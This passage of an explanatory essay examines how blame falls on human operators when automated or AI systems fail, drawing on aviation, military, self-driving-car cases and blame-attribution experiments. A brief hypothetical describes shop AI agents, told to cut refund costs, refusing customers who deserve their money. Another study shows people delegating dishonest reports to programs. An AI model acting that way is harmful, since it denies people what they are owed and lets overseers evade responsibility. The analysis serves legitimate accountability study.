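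Finally, someone has to be able to read the records. The shop's contract with the vendor should say how long the vendor keeps them and how quickly it must hand them over. A court may be able to order disclosure, but Anna Keller shouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit to get an explanation. If the vendor objects that its logs would reveal trade secrets, the two companies could let an independent investigator see them.

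The logs will also contain other customers' bank details, including those of the Anna Keller who received the money. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive entries with codes. If the shop and the vendor used the same code for the same account, an investigator could see that the payment went to a different account from the one on the order, without learning either account number.

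## Who is blamed when humans and machines fail together

A complete log can show which agent chose the wrong Anna Keller, but people often blame someone before anyone has read it. The shop's supervising manager would be easy to blame because he could have paused the system and the payment was on the daily list he received, even though he had almost no chance of noticing the mistake.

Elish (2019) named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure, and this protects the technology, which still looks sound if everyone blames human error.

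### Pilots who had to rescue the autopilot

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose computers normally corrected their mistakes. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people on board died, four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

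American headlines focused on the pilots. A typical report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Press coverage of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident was similar. Within two weeks a front page blamed "human error", although the control room had no direct gauge for the water level that the operators misjudged.

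Elish accepts that the pilots and the reactor operators made mistakes, but she objects that designers had asked them to watch a machine for hours and then take over within seconds, which people do badly. Under certification rules, an autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

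Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians saw a message that no dose had been delivered, and newspapers and lawsuits blamed the manufacturer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months looking for the cause. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and when they could see that something was wrong. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they show how operators can be blamed but not how often this happens.

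### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The 2003 shootdowns by the Patriot, an American air-defence system, are a fairer test of Elish's argument because she does not discuss them. On 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

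The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence.

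The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also had no codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course, but they had no indication of this.

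The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and the Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system had made one serious error per million observations, then over two million observations it would have wrongly identified two friendly aircraft as targets. Most crews would never have seen the kind of error they were supposed to catch.

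British investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and did not make it a crumple zone. They listed eight contributory factors, including those rules, the classification criteria, the training and the planning of flight routes. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. This was fair to the soldiers, but the published summary doesn't identify who chose the criteria or who put the battery into action without its communications equipment.

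The published findings on White's death focus more on the operators. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two batteries had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how. News reports reproduced by the AI Incident Database add that the release took more than 20 months because the head of US Central Command had asked for a review of the findings. The official who gave this explanation did not know the review's outcome, and it is unclear from these accounts whether the army punished anyone. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men" responsible.

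The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. These additions matter as much as the control. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. If the army had given such officers the final decision and changed nothing else, they would have taken more of the blame while still having the same minute to decide and the same screen to rely on.

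### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Elish recounts how quickly attention turned to Vasquez. Television stations repeated footage of her glancing down just before the impact, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver.

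The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about their tendency to grow complacent, and attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

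| What investigators found | Who controlled it | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | Vasquez | Three years' supervised probation |
| The software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings | Uber | None |
| The Volvo's own automatic braking was off during self-driving | Uber | None |
| One operator sat in the car, where there had once been two | Uber | None |
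| Managers rarely checked how operators behaved | Uber | None |
| The state supervised testing too little | Arizona | None |

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez was criminally charged.

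She fits Elish's description only in part, because she had real control. Unlike the Patriot crew, she had a clear view of what the machine was doing, a working brake and one simple duty, which she neglected. But people who watch a car drive correctly for hours are likely to look away sooner or later, and Uber had made the car's safety depend on one person not doing so. The prosecution may have been justified, but it left no one to answer in court for most of what the investigators found. A poor safety culture is not in itself a crime, so prosecutors can find it easier to charge the person in the driver's seat.

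### How blame changes with the machine's autonomy

Researchers can study blame by changing one detail of a story, such as how autonomous a machine is, and asking people to judge each version. They can't do this with a real accident. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind, each with between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. In every story, a human and an AI system both play a part in a theft from hacked bank accounts. The AI does the hacking in four of the five experiments. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how far it caused the losses and how much it was to blame. The two parties' scores did not have to add up to 100.

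In the second experiment, the story changed according to how much the AI decided for itself:

| What the AI decided | User as cause | AI as cause | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The method: the user asked it only to make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The method and the goal | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

Participants' judgments changed greatly when the AI chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants still judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same conduct. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts, participants rated the human over 90 as a cause and the AI below 30.

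The results also changed when the story included the company that developed the AI. In one version, this developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, although it was far removed from the theft. Their ratings of the user were lower than in the story without a developer, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants seemed to treat the two human parties as alternative causes, but neither as an alternative to the AI.

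The last experiment comes closest to a team of agents. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average score as a cause dropped from 51 to 25, and the score for blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. Each version was a separate experiment with its own participants, so part of the drop may come from differences between the groups. Even so, the result is uncomfortable for the shop, because anyone who hears that an orchestrator, a retrieval agent and a payments agent handled the refund may give less thought to the people who connected them.

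These results look like the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since people mostly blamed the AI and put little blame on the user. Two differences between the stories and the accidents may explain this. Unlike Vasquez, the user in the stories had not taken a job watching the machine. Participants could also blame the AI as much as they liked, whereas a court can hold only a person or a company responsible. Such stories can isolate what changes a judgement, but their readers know all the relevant facts at once and never see footage of a driver looking down.

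### When jurors may not blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot be held at fault. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

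In the first round, 190 participants passed the checks in both cases, and 69 of them (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants did so in about a quarter of all judgements, mostly in the manuscript and deleted-data cases. Those who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues used two yardsticks to see where the AI's share went. The first assumes that the deploying company should take over all of it, as an employer does for an employee. The second removes the AI and enlarges everyone else's share in proportion, as if the AI had never been in the case. One participant's answers about the leaked manuscript show the difference:

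| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If all shares grow in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

By the first measure, the participant assigned 25 points too many to the victim and the user. By the second, the excess was about 17 points. The deployer received less fault than before, even though the AI it had deployed no longer took a share. If the author had lost $100,000 and a court deducted her own share of the fault, this participant's change of mind would have cut her compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

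Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 such judgements (73%) by the first measure, and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the second, which cannot apply to two judgements that gave the AI all the fault. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias, because the first measure usually also counts participants who simply enlarge every share in proportion, which shows no bias against anyone. In two of the four cases, the researchers had also described the deployer as playing no part in causing the harm, so participants who did not give it the AI's share were not obviously mistaken.

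The experiment also had no group that answered twice without hearing the legal rule, so some participants may have changed their answers simply because they thought again. All of them had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and then argue with each other. Some participants did reason in line with the first yardstick. One wrote that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

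In a third round, some participants learned of rules, such as joint and several liability, under which a small change in fault greatly changes who pays. They moved their answers across a rule's threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not heard of such a rule. Those who gave reasons for moving did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it might have to pay everything, and justified this by citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of AI without tempting many jurors to invent fault. The rule would help a victim when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not when it shifts to the victim.

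### Whether delegating makes people less honest

People who expect a machine to absorb the blame may also behave differently before anything goes wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules telling a program what to report for each roll. No more than 16% were honest when they only had to set the program's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

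It is hard to write the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" without noticing that it is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine. A manager at the shop could likewise benefit without giving a dishonest order. If he tells the agents to cut the cost of refunds and they refuse customers who deserve their money, he can say afterwards that he never asked for that.

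The die rolls show what people did for small sums but not why, and feeling less responsible is only one possible reason. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Kirchkamp and Strobel asked participants directly how responsible and guilty they felt. Participants decided in pairs how to divide money between themselves and others, some with a human partner and some with a computer. Those with a computer felt no less responsible or guilty, and their choices hardly differed. Whether the partner is a machine may therefore matter less than how much it lets a person leave unsaid.

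### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Not all of the 16 American workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) had to defend a machine's decisions. The six doctors used AI as an assistant and made the final decision themselves. The five workers in the management group, including two crew members at a chain, were expected to follow the AI's schedule or recommendation. They could depart from it but had to justify doing so, while following it needed no explanation.

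The five finance workers came closest to being a crumple zone. Software approved or refused loans, and they had to tell the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. Another recalled two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he couldn't explain why. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters, and they thought it was misguided to refuse them loans. The software gave them few ways to record such an exception or change the result.

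Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for a situation in which a worker still has to answer for an outcome after the authority to decide it has passed to the AI. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes the same situation, drawing on several years of research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. According to SmarterArticles, that research found that when employees could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept whatever the AI had decided.

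Interviews are good evidence of how workers experience their jobs, but these don't establish that anyone punished the five workers for a bad loan decision. Because all five worked in finance, the strain may come partly from the industry. Each worker also dealt with only one system. Researchers have barely begun to study who gets blamed in chains of agents like the shop's, where the employee facing the customer may not know which agent made the decision.

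### Whether naming someone in advance protects her

In several of the accidents, it was already clear who was accountable, so the usual reason for naming someone did not apply. Uber had put Vasquez in the car to take over, and the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire. As Elish notes, American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. None of these assignments gave the person more time or a better view of the problem. An organisation that names whoever sits closest to the machine is deciding in advance who will be blamed, even if that person could not have prevented the failure.

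Naming who is responsible can also reduce scapegoating if it includes the people who made the earlier decisions. Suppose Uber had recorded in advance which executives were responsible for switching off the Volvo's automatic braking and for removing the second operator. Vasquez would still have had to explain why she was looking at her phone, but the public and the prosecutors would have known who else was responsible, and for which decision. Similarly, the PRA could fine Abarca over TSB's failed migration because the bank had put his duties in writing beforehand.

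The named person's powers have to match what she must answer for. A loan officer who has to defend refusals should be able to add missing facts to a case, send it back and get a reply. A safety driver who cannot stay alert for a whole shift should be able to insist on a second person in the car. If a senior colleague overrules either of them, he should put his own name to that decision and answer for what follows.

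The log should also show what powers the reviewer had. Tech Policy Press' *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* notes that a log records an approval as a human decision, but not whether approving was the only practical choice. It calls the reviewer's position "agency without authority". It would be much harder to blame her unfairly if the log also showed how long she had to decide, what she could see and what happened the last time she refused.

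An organisation can check whether it has made the right person accountable before anything goes wrong. It can take a plausible failure and ask when that person could have prevented it, and with what information. In the refund case, the supervising manager could have opened the right record in time only by luck. The director could have prevented the failure before the launch by asking what the search does with two customers of the same name, so it is fair to hold her accountable for not asking.
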